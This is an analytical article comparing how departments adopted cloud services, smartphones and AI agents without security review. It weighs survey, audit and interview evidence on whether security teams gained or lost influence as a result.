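# What the cloud and mobile transitions show about security control over AI agent deployment

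## What is being compared: cloud, mobile and AI agents

Most large organisations expect their security team to review new technology before staff start using it, but staff often do not wait. From 2006 departments rented storage and software over the internet. From about 2007 employees read company email on their own smartphones. Since 2025 employees have been running AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Much of this was business-led adoption, meaning that departments or employees chose the technology and started using it, and the security review happened late or not at all.

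The comparison is about whether security teams end up with more or less control over a technology after departments push it into use, and how much they have to clean up. Agents are too new to answer this, but cloud services and smartphones are old enough to serve as a guide, though two cases are not enough to establish a general rule.

### The security team and the approval gate

The security team and the IT department have different jobs, though people easily confuse them and in small firms the same person does both. IT buys the laptops, runs the email and keeps the network up. The security team works out who should have access to what, looks for weaknesses, watches for intruders and leads the response when one gets in. The two jobs can conflict. For example, an IT manager and a security analyst can both be doing their jobs well when one wants to deliver a new system on Friday and the other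 wants two more weeks to test it.

The head of the security team is usually called the chief information security officer, or CISO. *'Cyber security is a dark art'* (2022), an interview study of the role, describes security as expertise that is opaque to non-specialists. The CISO therefore acts as an interpreter for senior colleagues, and the study even uses the word "soothsayer" to describe the role.

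The team's main formal control is the approval gate, a review that a system must pass before it goes live. Suppose a marketing department wants an online tool to manage its customer mailing list. It files a request that describes the tool, the data it will hold and the people who will use it. Security staff judge how much harm a failure could do, set the protections the tool needs and check whether it has them. The US federal government has a heavily documented process for the next steps. Assessors list the deficiencies, and a plan sets out how to correct them. Under the current rules from NIST, the US standards agency, officials then analyse the remaining risk, choose a response, decide whether to approve the system and report the decision. The rules list these as separate tasks so that each outcome is visible.

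A senior official, not the security team, decides whether to authorise a system. NIST defines this as a management decision in which the official explicitly accepts the risk. Butler and Douglas, in a guide for teams that build federal software, call this person the Authorizing Official. A security team can therefore do everything right, object, and still be overruled. The gate guarantees that the team is heard and that a named person accepts the risk. ISC2's *Importance of Correctly Scoping Your Systems* (2021) stresses that an approval is a programme to manage after launch, not a one-off.

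A department that bypasses the gate skips the check and leaves the organisation with no list of known deficiencies and no manager who has accepted them.

### Three waves

Amazon opened its S3 storage service on 14 March 2006. Its launch announcement, *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006), gave a price of $0.15 per gigabyte per month with no minimum fee. Storing a hundred gigabytes therefore cost $15 a month, which a manager could charge to a company card without asking anyone. Developers wanted it first, because they no longer had to buy and run their own machines. One early user, a science team at Berkeley, needed room for 60 million images of dust-particle experiments, but only for a few months. Amazon's cloud chief, Andy Jassy, said the service would free developers from worrying about where to store data and "whether it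 will be safe and secure", which had been the security team's job in companies that had one.

A cloud service could access only what people copied into it or connected to it, though that could include a whole customer database. Each stored item could be private or public, and the customer had to choose the correct setting. AWS's *Our Origins* describes the intended customer as anyone, "even a kid in a college dorm room".

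Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, and the first Android phone followed in 2008. The pressure to allow these phones at work came from individual employees, including senior executives, who had already bought one and wanted their work email on it. The phones could access mail, calendars, contacts and attachments, and later a growing set of company applications. The difficulty was that company data now sat on a device that the employee owned and could lose.

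*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an AI agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry those actions out, such as a command line, a file system or a browser. Both a commercial coding assistant and an employee's script of a few dozen lines fit this definition. Agents existed in research before 2025 but did not do much useful work. On SWE-bench, a test built from 2,294 real software problems, the best model at first solved 1.96%, and an early agent, SWE-agent, later solved 12.5%. The products that programmers adopted in large numbers, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, arrived in 2025. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes programmers as the first everyday users, with analysts, marketers and managers now following.

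An agent on a laptop normally runs with its user's privileges, so it can open and change whatever that person can. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change something, rather than look something up, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. The risk from a cloud account depended on what people had put in it, and the risk from a lost phone on what was in its owner's mailbox. An agent starts with all of its user's privileges, which are extensive if the user is a system administrator.

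### Security influence

Security influence means a security team's practical power to know about a deployment, set conditions on it, delay it, stop it or fund its protection. Job titles and policy documents are poor evidence of that power. Five signs of it are easier to observe.

- Knowledge of the deployment. The test is to compare the team's own inventory with what a scan or the expense claims turn up.
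- A say before launch. What counts is the share of systems that go through review before anyone uses them, and whether reviews ever change anything.
- Power to stop it. A team that has switched off a system over a department's objections clearly has this. If the power exists on paper and nobody has ever used it, an outsider cannot tell.
- Budget, both for the team and for protecting the particular technology.
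- Access to top management, meaning regular contact with the chief executive or the board.

Most of the other signs of control depend on knowing that a system exists. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 systems that departments had set up without IT. Once found, these were phased out, replaced or kept under IT or business management, and none of this can happen until someone finds the system. Access to top management is probably the weakest sign, since a CISO can brief the board every quarter and still learn about a new system from news reports.

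The signs of security control can also move in opposite directions, so "more" or "less" may be the wrong kind of answer. For example, a breach can double a security budget while departments keep launching whatever they like.

### Security debt

Suppose a developer builds a login page and forgets to encrypt the passwords. *Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025) uses much the same example to explain a single vulnerability. If the developer corrects the page the next day, the flaw is gone. If instead twenty other teams copy the flawed page into their own systems and the developer then leaves, the organisation has security debt. Correcting the original still takes an hour, but it doesn't fix the copies, and nobody has a list of them.

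Boufaied and colleagues, who interviewed 22 software practitioners in ten countries, treat security debt as vulnerabilities that accumulate because nobody resolves them. Some of it is deliberate, a shortcut to meet a deadline, and some comes from ignorance. Their study covers only flaws in applications. Cloud services, phones and agents need a broader definition: the known and unknown weaknesses left by deploying first and securing later, which remain until someone fixes or retires them. Examples include forgotten accounts, public folders and passwords that never expire. In *Security Debt in Practice*, a lecture with the same title as the study, Kruke quotes a practitioner who held one hand high to show how secure the system should be and the other lower to show how secure it was, and described the debt as the gap between them.

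Because debt is a stock, its size depends on how fast new weaknesses arrive and on the retirement rate, the share of existing weaknesses removed in a given period. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, among outside suppliers, half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions in cloud accounts were still unfixed after more than seven months. At a steady pace, that is a retirement rate of a little over 8% a month. A company that removed weaknesses at that rate and added 20 new ones every month would eventually have about 240, the level at which removals match additions.

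In practice, removal is less steady. The same suppliers resolved half of their problems with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed every case. Suppliers seem to fix the easy cases quickly and leave the rest open for longer.

### What the evidence can show

Much of the evidence on these matters comes from opinion surveys. Surveys can cover things that outsiders can't measure, such as who approved a tool or whether the CISO had a say. But respondents report what they believe or are willing to admit, and an IT chief cannot count unapproved tools he has not found. Dollar estimates are even less reliable. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, found that a few very large answers dominate most surveys of cybercrime losses, and that one or two responses can account for more than half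 of the total. In a survey of 1,000 firms, a single respondent who reports a $50 million loss raises the average by $50,000.

Technical scans measure the systems themselves, so they don't rely on what people believe about those systems. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies that link security measures to actual incidents, describes a trade-off between network scans, which give good data about only the internet-facing part of an organisation, and questionnaires, which give poor data about all of it. Scans also can't show whether a manager approved what they find. Agents are hard to detect as well. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers, but only about a third of its scans caught an agent that ran intermittently.

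The unit of measurement matters as much as the method. The review cites Meyer and colleagues (2023), who found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise for individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. It also cites the insurance broker Marsh, which compared eleven security measures with the claims that companies filed and found that multi-factor authentication had the smallest benefit. Both results may well be right, because a company can protect most of its accounts and still lose its data through one it missed.

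Organisational studies, usually built on interviews, are the best source on how decisions get made. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (Da Silva, 2022) draws on conversations with 15 CISOs and six senior leaders from 18 UK-based businesses about what a CISO is for. Such studies can explain how a security team comes to lose an argument, but a sample of 18 businesses is too small to show how often that happens.

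Breach datasets record real harm. Verizon's covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, and it counts a case as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. But a case is included only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed, and the details reached one of Verizon's contributors. Ransomware appears in 48% of the breaches, but Verizon warns that this does not mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. Breaches involving unapproved technology may be missed more often than others, since a break-in through an account that nobody knew about is presumably harder to notice.

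Companies that sell security products fund a good deal of this research. A sponsor can bias a study without falsifying numbers, because it chooses the topic, the wording of the questions and the headline result. For example, IBM (2026) sponsors and analyses the best-known annual study of breach costs, which the Ponemon Institute conducts. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the kinds of product that the findings favour, but adds that this does not make the data wrong. It also notes that 68% of organisations in the 2026 study had no AI governance policy in place, but that this figure includes 33% who were writing one. The concern about bias also applies to academic work. The 2024 review appeared in a journal, but its authors have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer whose own research is among the studies it covers.

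IBM's study is also limited because all 602 organisations in it had suffered a breach. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) states that roughly one in five organisations reported an AI-related breach, but that figure applies only to organisations that had been breached. The rate among all firms depends on how many suffer any breach. If 10% do in a given year, then about 2% of all firms have an AI-related breach, and if half do, about 10% have one. IBM surveyed no unbreached firms, so its data cannot show which figure is closer to the true rate.

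The same gap makes it hard to draw conclusions about causes. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems, but only 40% of the whole sample reported having such controls. If both questions meant the same thing, about half of the organisations whose breach did not involve AI also lacked them. The study has no figure for organisations that had no breach.

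## How departments adopted technology without security review

People often bypassed security review without trying to. A review usually began with a trigger such as a purchase order or a request to install software, and cloud services and smartphones let people start work without either.

### A cloud tool on a company card

Suppose the marketing department that wanted an online tool for its customer mailing list never files the request. A campaign starts in three weeks, and IT has a three-month backlog. A manager finds a service that costs $50 a month, or $600 a year. Her company requires approval only for purchases above $1,000, so she pays by card and claims the money back. She signs up with her work email address, ticks a box to accept the provider's terms and uploads the customer list. By the end of the afternoon, four colleagues have logins. Six months later, every campaign runs through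 the tool, and IT first learns of it when someone forgets a password and calls the help desk.

Employees who paid by card bypassed the purchasing department, which might have asked who had approved the purchase. They could sign up without a technician creating an account for them. When they ticked the box to accept the terms, they committed the company to a contract that no lawyer or security analyst had read.

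A spending limit works as a security control only if the risky purchases are the expensive ones. The price of cloud services had little to do with how sensitive the data was. At Amazon's 2006 price, storing a million one-kilobyte customer records would have cost 15 cents a month.

The same thing happened at NASA, which had formal authorisation rules. An audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Progress in Adopting Cloud-Computing Technologies* (2013), found that several NASA centres had moved systems and data to public clouds without the knowledge or consent of the agency's chief information officer. NASA was then spending about $10 million on cloud services, less than 1% of its IT budget. In four of the five cloud contracts the auditors examined, NASA staff had accepted the provider's standard terms, which set no performance measures and did not address federal privacy or security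 rules. One service, which delivered content for more than 100 NASA websites, had run for over two years without written authorisation, a security plan or the required annual test.

Most of the officials involved probably did not think they were breaking a rule. The auditors surveyed 15 CIOs at NASA's centres and directorates, and only three said they needed to coordinate with headquarters before moving data to a public cloud. The auditors blamed headquarters for not making this clear.

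NASA then set up a central register of cloud services. A follow-up audit, *Security of NASA's Cloud Computing Services* (2017), found 20 more services that were not on it. Local security officials had approved 14 of these. The other six lacked an authorisation or a security plan, and nobody had tested their controls. Counting all 20 as unreviewed would therefore have overstated the problem more than threefold. Several services on the register also lacked authorisation.

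### A phone connected to work email

Now suppose a sales representative buys a smartphone with her own money in 2009. She opens the mail settings and types in her work address and password. The mail server checks the password but not who owns the phone, and within minutes her messages, calendar and contacts are on it. She starts answering customers from the train, and when she opens a price list, the phone keeps a copy. The company has bought nothing, installed nothing and created no new account, so nothing prompts a review. Someone could find the phone in the mail server's log, but unlike the marketing tool, it doesn't appear on an expense claim.

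A company could set its mail server to refuse unknown devices, but then it had to deal with requests for exceptions. Suppose the rule allows only company-issued phones, and the chief executive asks the help desk to connect a new personal phone. The technician who takes the call can't realistically refuse, and the CISO may never hear about it. Once the finance director and other senior staff get the same exception, the rule applies only to employees too junior to ask for one.

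IT knows about the executive's phone, unlike the sales representative's, but nobody has assessed the risk or recorded who accepted it.

### How much security teams knew

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice in the cloud, made an early attempt to measure unapproved cloud use. Its *Cloud Adoption Practices & Priorities* (2015) surveyed 212 IT and security professionals. Skyhigh Networks sponsored the survey, and one of its managers co-wrote the report. The company sold software for finding unapproved cloud services, so it had an interest in high numbers.

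Nearly 72% of respondents did not know how many shadow IT applications their company had but wanted to know, according to the alliance's press release (2015). SC Magazine's *Executives concerned about cloud security, report shows* reports that 8% knew and 20% neither knew nor cared. In total, 92% did not know, and about 17 people did. The survey defined shadow IT as technology spending and implementation outside the IT department, a definition broad enough to include a tool that marketing bought with IT's approval.

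Sources describe another of the survey's figures, 61%, in two ways. The press release reports that executives at 61% of companies "are now involved" in decisions about the security of cloud data. *CSA Survey* (Coles, 2015), a summary by the Skyhigh manager who co-wrote the report, reports that cloud security is an executive-level and board-level concern at 61% of companies, and SC Magazine reports much the same. A board can be concerned about cloud data without deciding anything, so the figure is weak evidence that executives had taken charge.

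People who did go through security review also put pressure on the reviewers. Coles reports that 49% of the IT professionals had felt pressure to approve an application that they thought fell short of the company's security requirements, so an approved application had not necessarily met them. CRN's *Cloud Survey Finds Organizations Lack Acceptable Use Policies* reports that about half of the companies had a policy on cloud use, but only 16% fully enforced one.

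Two years later the alliance and Skyhigh published *Custom Applications and IaaS Trends 2017*, about software that companies write for themselves. ("IaaS" is rented computing infrastructure, such as Amazon's.) They surveyed 314 people in software development, IT, security and operations. The average firm had 464 custom applications, and security staff were aware of 38.4% of them, according to Skyhigh Networks' press release, *New Skyhigh Cloud Security Alliance Report Reveals Growing Security Compliance Challenges*.

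That percentage compares estimates, not counts from an inventory. Dark Reading's *The New Shadow IT Custom Data Center Applications*, written from Skyhigh's perspective, reports that security teams estimated an average of 179 custom applications, against 464 for the research as a whole. The two averages are comparable only if the security staff worked at firms of similar size to everyone else's, because the number of applications varies widely with company size. SecurityWeek's *IaaS Creating New Variant of Shadow IT* reports as few as 22 custom applications at companies with under 1,000 employees and an average of 788 at those with more than 50,000.

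IT departments also knew about these applications. SecurityWeek quotes the report as saying that security staff knew of only 38.4% "of the applications known to IT administrators", and about 61% of the applications still ran in the companies' own data centres. The Dark Reading article calls them "custom cloud applications", which is therefore wrong for most of them. If the estimates are even roughly right, security teams were unaware of systems that IT knew about and often ran, so IT approval did not mean that security had reviewed them.

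Canale and Soulis present the claim that CIOs vastly underestimate shadow IT as a conclusion of a review of 107 studies. The review, *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), makes the claim in its introduction and cites a news story for it. The 107 studies therefore did not establish the claim, though it may well be true, and the alliance's survey also suggests it.

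### Why people did not wait

The usual explanation is that IT was too slow. In *Out of the Shadows*, Hatter (2016) writes that departments bypass IT when they think a service will arrive too late or offer poor value. She had found plenty of shadow IT when she became CIO at McAfee, which sells security software.

The volume of requests helps explain why reviews were slow. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Cloud Balancing Act for IT* (2016), security professionals reported an average of 10.6 requests a month for new cloud services, or about 127 a year. If each review took an analyst three days, a year's requests would take 381 working days, more than one person can work in a year. Each new request would then wait longer than the last, and a department with a deadline would have good reason to skip the review.

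Klotz and colleagues found a wider range of causes. Of the studies they reviewed, 21% mentioned slowness in the IT department, 41% mentioned poor understanding between IT and other departments, and 41% mentioned shortcomings in the existing systems. These percentages measure how often researchers mentioned each cause, not how often it occurred. Still, they suggest that a faster IT department would have solved only part of the problem, because a department that quickly gets the wrong system will still look for another.

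Better official systems might not have been enough either. One study in the review compared employees who used unapproved systems with colleagues who did not, and found no difference in how useful the two groups thought the official system was. Some employees like their own tools or copy the people around them.

Many employees also did not realise they were breaking rules. Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know it, and another in which four of nine organisations had no policy covering shadow IT. Together with the NASA survey, these findings suggest that less of shadow IT was deliberate rule-breaking than the term implies.

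### Innovation or unmanaged risk

Much of this adoption was probably useful, since the employees closest to a task often knew best what it needed. In one example from the review, employees built a web platform that combined construction drawings, order scheduling and cost calculations for sales staff and engineers. A third of the 107 studies mentioned gains in productivity and a quarter mentioned innovation.

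A third of them also mentioned security and privacy risks, and people's view of those risks depended on their job. In one study of cloud adoption, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did. One would expect this when the department gets the benefit and much of the damage from a leak would fall on customers and the rest of the company. The marketing manager can judge whether her tool saves time, but she is badly placed to judge how much losing the list would harm the company.

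The best evidence of whether the systems were useful is what organisations did when they found them. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 departmental systems, which draws on 35 interviews about organisations based in Germany and Switzerland. The organisations replaced eleven of the systems, phased out four, transferred four to IT and left eight with the departments that had set them up. Keeping 12 of the 27 would be surprising if the systems were mostly a nuisance. Even the eleven replacements suggest that the need was real, since someone thought the job worth a new system.

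One failed system belonged to a recycling company. A subsidiary wanted to route its trucks by GPS, but IT had no system to offer and did not want to build one. The subsidiary hired a consultant, but the software firm he worked with went bankrupt and the devices soon became outdated. IT got involved only after the system was in the trucks, and the company eventually dropped it without a replacement. By contrast, a market data system at a mid-sized bank worked well and had many users. The bank kept it and handed it to IT.

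In this small sample, departments could usually keep a tool that was already in wide use when it was discovered. Organisations discontinued only two of the eight most widely used systems. The sample may also be skewed, because interviewees could choose which systems to discuss and people tend to remember the dramatic ones.

Security played a small part in these decisions, mainly through the strictness of IT policy. The study also attributed the outcomes to technical faults, dependence on a few key people, the importance of the task, how widely people used the system, and trust between IT and the department. A system could survive discovery because it was popular and reliable, even if no one had shown it was safe.

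None of this research measures losses. Most of it consists of interviews and case studies, which can't show whether unapproved tools led to more breaches than approved ones. It does support a narrower point made by Klotz and colleagues, that departments can get the same benefits from a system IT knows about, and that the risks are then easier to reduce. The argument for innovation therefore supports letting departments choose their own tools much more than it supports hiding those tools from IT. The objection that telling IT means waiting for a review is fair where reviews take months, but weak where they take a day.

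### What made bypass easy

Cloud services avoided purchase approval because they cost less than the spending limit. A smartphone could cost several hundred dollars, but the employee paid for it, so the company had no purchase to approve. Canale and Soulis start their growth model for unapproved agents from another drop in cost, the cost of building a tool.

Companies that let only IT install software on office computers could block new programs, even if they had never thought of this as a security review. Cloud tools and phones bypassed that control because neither required anyone to install software on an office computer. Cloud tools ran in the browser that was already there, and phones came with a mail program.

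Personal ownership caused more trouble with phones than with cloud accounts. A company could take back or erase its own laptops, but erasing an employee's phone could also delete personal photographs and private messages. With cloud accounts, the company could lose control of its customer list if the marketing manager who had opened the account left with the only administrator password.

The pressure on NASA to use the cloud came from the US budget office, which told federal agencies to consider cloud services first for new IT investments. It also required them to move one existing service to the cloud by December 2011 and two more by June 2012. NASA met the June deadline, but its CIO's office had no contract that dealt properly with cloud security until six months later, in December 2012. When the auditors reported in 2013, NASA's centres still did not have to use that contract.

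## Whether security teams gained or lost influence

The evidence mostly supports the hypothesis that security teams lost control over which technology was adopted but later gained money and access to top management. When a department moved its customer list to a cloud service without asking, the security team lost its say over that service. In the years that followed, many security teams got bigger budgets and their leaders began briefing boards. However, these gains seem to have come from publicity about breaches, and they did not restore the power to refuse new technology.

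| Sign of influence | Cloud | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the deployment | Fell after 2006, still low in 2017 | Fell after 2007, partial in 2024 |
| A say before launch | Fell after 2006 | Fell after 2007 |
| Power to stop it | Weak, trend unknown | Weak, no clear change from 2019 to 2021 |
| Budget | Security budgets as a whole were rising by 2015 | Rising by 2022 at the latest |
| Access to top management | Rose between 2012 and 2015, for security as a whole | The same |

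Security teams' losses of influence are less certain than their gains, because nobody seems to have measured how much control they had at the start. Georgia Tech's repeated survey of company boards began in 2008, two years after Amazon launched S3, and Verizon's survey of mobile security began in 2018. Security teams never had complete control, either. InformationWeek's *CIO Influence Shifts as Cloud Spending Rises* points out that staff had been bringing in their own PCs, floppy disks and Palm Pilots for decades.

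### Knowledge and a say before launch

Few respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's 2015 survey knew how much shadow IT their company had. In a survey by Ivanti, which sells device management software, 74% of respondents said IT discovered shadow projects through conversations and relationships, and 51% said it discovered them by monitoring network traffic.

IT oversight of mobile projects was still incomplete 17 years after the first iPhone. Verizon's *2024 Mobile Security Index Report*, a survey of 600 people responsible for security, found that IT had oversight of all mobile projects at 58% of organisations. Oversight of connected devices, such as sensors and cameras, may even have declined. In 2022, 53% of organisations had security standards that covered all their connected-device projects, but only 39% did in 2024. The share that coordinated these projects centrally fell from 48%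 in 2022 to either 37% or 47% in 2024, as the report gives both figures.

The most often quoted figure on who chose cloud services comes from a commercial survey by Accenture, a consulting firm that advises on such purchases. CIO Dive's *One-third of shadow IT services present significant risk to the enterprise* reports that 60% of more than 1,800 respondents said IT had no significant influence on their choice of service provider, but it does not describe the respondents. The question also covered only IT's influence on that choice. A security team could have no part in choosing a provider and still set conditions that the provider had to meet.

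Of the buyers surveyed, 77% thought IT lacked the skills to buy services this way, and 39% thought it contributed little to choosing them.

IT kept much of the responsibility for cloud services after other departments began choosing them. The research firm IDG surveyed 450 IT leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the US, UK, Ireland and Germany. Snow Software, which sells tools for tracking cloud spending, paid for the survey. InformationWeek reports that department heads were gaining power through their cloud purchases, while IT was still usually responsible for budget, security and compliance. The IT leaders worried about answering for things they could not control, yet 78% agreed that letting departments own their IT spending was good for the organisation. CISOs might have answered differently, since they would have to deal with a leak.

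### The power to refuse

Banning a cloud service did not always end its use. Skyhigh analysed data on more than 30 million users and looked at companies that had a policy for controlling shadow IT. According to CIO Dive, IT at these companies endorsed 5.4% of the cloud services in use, permitted another 63.4%, and did not allow the remaining 31%. These are shares of services, so a banned tool with one user counts as much as an approved one with thousands.

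Verizon's Mobile Security Index comes closest to measuring this power for mobile. Verizon sells mobile service and security products, and several security companies contribute data to the index. For the first edition, Verizon (2018) surveyed about 600 people in the US and UK who buy and manage mobile devices. Bonderud (2018) reports that 32% of companies were sacrificing mobile security for speed. Verizon also asked about sacrificing security in later editions, and all of them included how many organisations had suffered a mobile security compromise.

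| Edition | Respondents | Had sacrificed mobile security | Had suffered a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 600 | 32% | 27% |
| 2019 | Over 600 | 48% | 33% |
| 2020 | Over 850 | 43% | 39% |
| 2021 | 865 | 45% | 23% |
| 2022 | 632 | 52%, on a different question | 45% |

The 2018 compromise rate comes from VentureBeat, and the 2019 rate comes from AP's *Businesses at risk for cyberattack but take few precautions* (2020).

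The jump from 32% to 48% is too big to be sampling error, although a change in question wording or in the people surveyed could explain part of it. Samples of this size can easily be off by three or four points, so the later changes, from 48% to 43% and then 45%, could be sampling error alone.

The 2022 figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The earlier question covered the past year, but in 2022 Verizon reported the share that had "previously" sacrificed security, and it included connected devices. The web page highlights for Verizon's *2025 Mobile Security Index* (2025) do not include a figure for this measure.

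The 2022 edition is still useful because it shows how often security staff resisted pressure. In that edition, 66% of companies had faced pressure to sacrifice mobile security "to get the job done". VentureBeat's *How zero trust can improve mobile security* reports that 79% of these gave in, which gives the 52% figure. Only about 14% of all companies had faced pressure and refused.

That looks like a weak veto, but "sacrificed" could mean anything from exempting one executive's phone to dropping encryption across the company. Some of the sacrifices were probably reasonable. In the 2021 edition, 76% of IT teams reported requests to relax their mobile policies, after a year when offices closed and many companies ran short of laptops.

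Lack of money was one of the less common reasons for sacrificing security. In the 2020 edition, Verizon found that among organisations that had done so, 62% cited expediency, 52% convenience and 46% profitability targets. *Verizon bumps up its 100G metro fiber optic network*, a news article that also covers the survey, adds that 27% cited a lack of budget and 26% a lack of IT expertise. A bigger security budget would have helped with the lack of money, but the deadlines and profit targets would have remained.

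### Whether the shortcuts caused compromises

Verizon's 2019 Mobile Security Index found that 46% of organisations that had sacrificed mobile security had suffered a compromise, compared with 24% of those that had not. Sacrificing security may well have raised the risk, but these figures cannot show by how much.

Company size alone could produce the same gap. Imagine 1,000 global companies with thousands of phones each and 1,000 local companies with a few dozen each. Suppose 700 of the global companies and 260 of the local ones sacrifice security, and that 60% of the global companies and 10% of the local ones suffer a compromise whether or not they sacrificed security. Then 446 of the 960 companies that sacrificed security (46%) suffer a compromise, compared with 254 of the other 1,040 (24%). These percentages match Verizon's, even though sacrificing security made no company in this example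 more likely to be compromised.

The real difference between large and small companies is probably smaller than in the imaginary example. Verizon's *Mobile Security Index 2022 Executive Summary* (2022) gives compromise rates of 61% for companies with a global presence and 43% for local ones. With those rates, the imaginary companies would show a gap of 8 points, not 22. So size probably explains some of the difference but not all.

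A compromise could also lead a company to report shortcuts, because the investigation may uncover ones it would otherwise have overlooked or forgotten. The same person also answered both questions, and someone willing to admit one embarrassing fact may be more willing to admit the other.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, describes a similar problem. Firms that invest more in security have often suffered more attacks, because many invest after a breach. Taken at face value, this would mean that security spending attracts attackers. To correct for this, the paper uses an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects a firm's precautions but has no other effect on its risk of attack. Verizon's figures are simple percentages with no such correction.

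Compromise rates clearly also depended on something other than whether organisations sacrificed security. Between the 2020 and 2021 editions, the share of organisations that suffered a compromise fell from 39% to 23%, although the share that sacrificed security barely changed.

### More money

Security budgets were growing by 2015. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), researchers at Southern Methodist University, interviewed 40 executives, mostly CISOs at large firms, between February and October of that year. IBM's security division paid for the study. SMU reports that 88% said their security budgets had increased and more than 80% described broad and growing support from senior managers and boards. Most attributed that support to news coverage of large breaches.

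Outside government, these CISOs struggled to find qualified staff, but money generally did not hold them back. Some senior managers wanted to move faster than the CISO thought wise, while others withheld part of the budget because they doubted that the team could carry out so many projects. According to the study, such interviews do not generalise to the whole profession. The budget increases also applied to security as a whole, so they do not show how much went to protecting cloud services.

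In the 2018 edition of Verizon's mobile survey, 61% of respondents expected their budgets to rise in the next year (Zurkus, 2018). By 2022, 85% of companies had a mobile security budget. In 2024, 84% had increased their mobile security spending over the past year, and in 2025 the share was 75%, according to SecurityWeek. These figures don't show how large the increases were. In the 2024 survey, 55% of organisations also had more users with more mobile devices than a year earlier, so spending per device may not have risen much.

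Some of the money came with extra work. In Ivanti's survey, which was also commercial, 92% of more than 275 respondents said their IT department had inherited shadow projects, an average of 7.1 per team. Ivanti reports that all respondents received extra budget, which is odd because 8% had not inherited any projects. It does not report whether the money covered the cost of running them. About 70% of respondents managed or led IT groups, so the extra budget went to IT, and security may have seen little of it.

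In the study of 27 departmental systems, by contrast, IT took over only four. Both results can be right, because Ivanti counted IT departments that had inherited at least one project, and an IT department that takes over only one system in seven will soon have inherited one.

### Access to top management

Boards paid much more attention to security in 2015 than in 2012. Georgia Tech surveyed directors and executives of very large companies in 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2015. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is being taken seriously around the globe* reports that the share whose boards were actively addressing computer and information security rose from 33% in 2012 to 63% in 2015. The share with a separate risk committee, which often took over oversight of cyber risk, rose from 8% in 2008 to 53% in 2015.

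Business Insurance reports that Jody Westby, who conducted the study, credited the increase to events that began with the breach at Target, a US retailer. The regional figures fit that explanation. Board attention rose from 40% to 85% in North America and from 19% to 58% in Europe, but stayed at 38% in Asia. The 2015 survey had only 121 respondents, so each regional figure comes from a small group. Even in 2015, only half the boards reviewed security budgets.

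Almost all CISOs now have regular contact with their boards. Splunk's *CISO Report 2025* (2025), from a company that sells security software, found that 83% of CISOs took part in board meetings somewhat often or most of the time. Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a survey by the advisory firm IANS and two partners, in which 95% of CISOs gave their boards regular updates. It also reports that many boards did little more than listen.

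Far fewer CISOs have both good access to top executives and influence in the boardroom. BetaNews' *CISOs take on extra responsibilities* reports that another IANS survey, of more than 830 CISOs and other security leaders, classed only 28% of CISOs this way.

Security chiefs' reporting lines changed little while board attention to security surged. Reporting lines matter because a CISO who reports to the chief information officer (CIO) may have to oppose her own boss's projects. In Georgia Tech's 2015 survey, 40% of security chiefs reported to the CIO, 22% to the chief executive and 8% to the finance chief. Business Insider's *CIOs reporting directly to CFOs can create massive cybersecurity headaches* notes that these proportions had stayed much the same since 2010.

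The share of CISOs who report to an executive outside IT may have risen recently, but surveys give little reason to believe that CISOs have moved out of IT over the long run. *The state of the chief information security officer role* (Sutherland, 2024) reports an IANS finding that the share was 26%. MSSP Alert puts it at 36% in the 2026 IANS survey of 662 CISOs. But Gartner (2015) had already found 38%. The surveys are not strictly comparable, because Gartner's 964 respondents, who were at large organisations in seven countries, worked in areas such as privacy and compliance as well as security (EC-MEA, *Growing Trend for Establishing Primary Security Function Outside of IT*).

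Security chiefs' job titles have improved more clearly. TechTarget's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports* reports that 47% of large enterprises have an executive-level security chief, up from 33% in 2023. The word "majority" in its title is an overstatement, since the IANS announcement, *2026 report finds executive level CISO titles more prevalent than ever* (Hildreth, 2026), calls the share a plurality.

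### How CISOs gain and lose authority

Interview studies help explain why a CISO with a budget and a slot at board meetings can still lose an argument with a department. In *CISOs and Organisational Culture*, Ashenden and Sasse (2013) interviewed five CISOs in oil, banking, insurance, media and government. They chose organisations that followed recognised good practice, then analysed the language the CISOs used. The CISOs struggled for credibility because they felt they lacked power, were unsure of their role and did not engage well with employees. They wanted staff to treat security as a normal part of business, but also talked about staff as if they were children who needed games and pizza to pay attention.

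One interviewee blamed the "treacle of middle management". He said senior managers wanted to do the right thing, but middle managers had conflicting objectives. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on launching by June will probably launch by June, even if the chief executive has announced that security comes first. Verizon's 2020 survey suggests much the same, since respondents cited time and profit targets far more often than budget.

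Ashenden and Sasse also suggest that senior managers may benefit from keeping security at a distance. Setting up a security team satisfies regulators and hands the responsibility to specialists, so executives can put their business tasks first. This would explain how a team could gain resources but no veto. But they interviewed no senior managers, so the motive is their inference.

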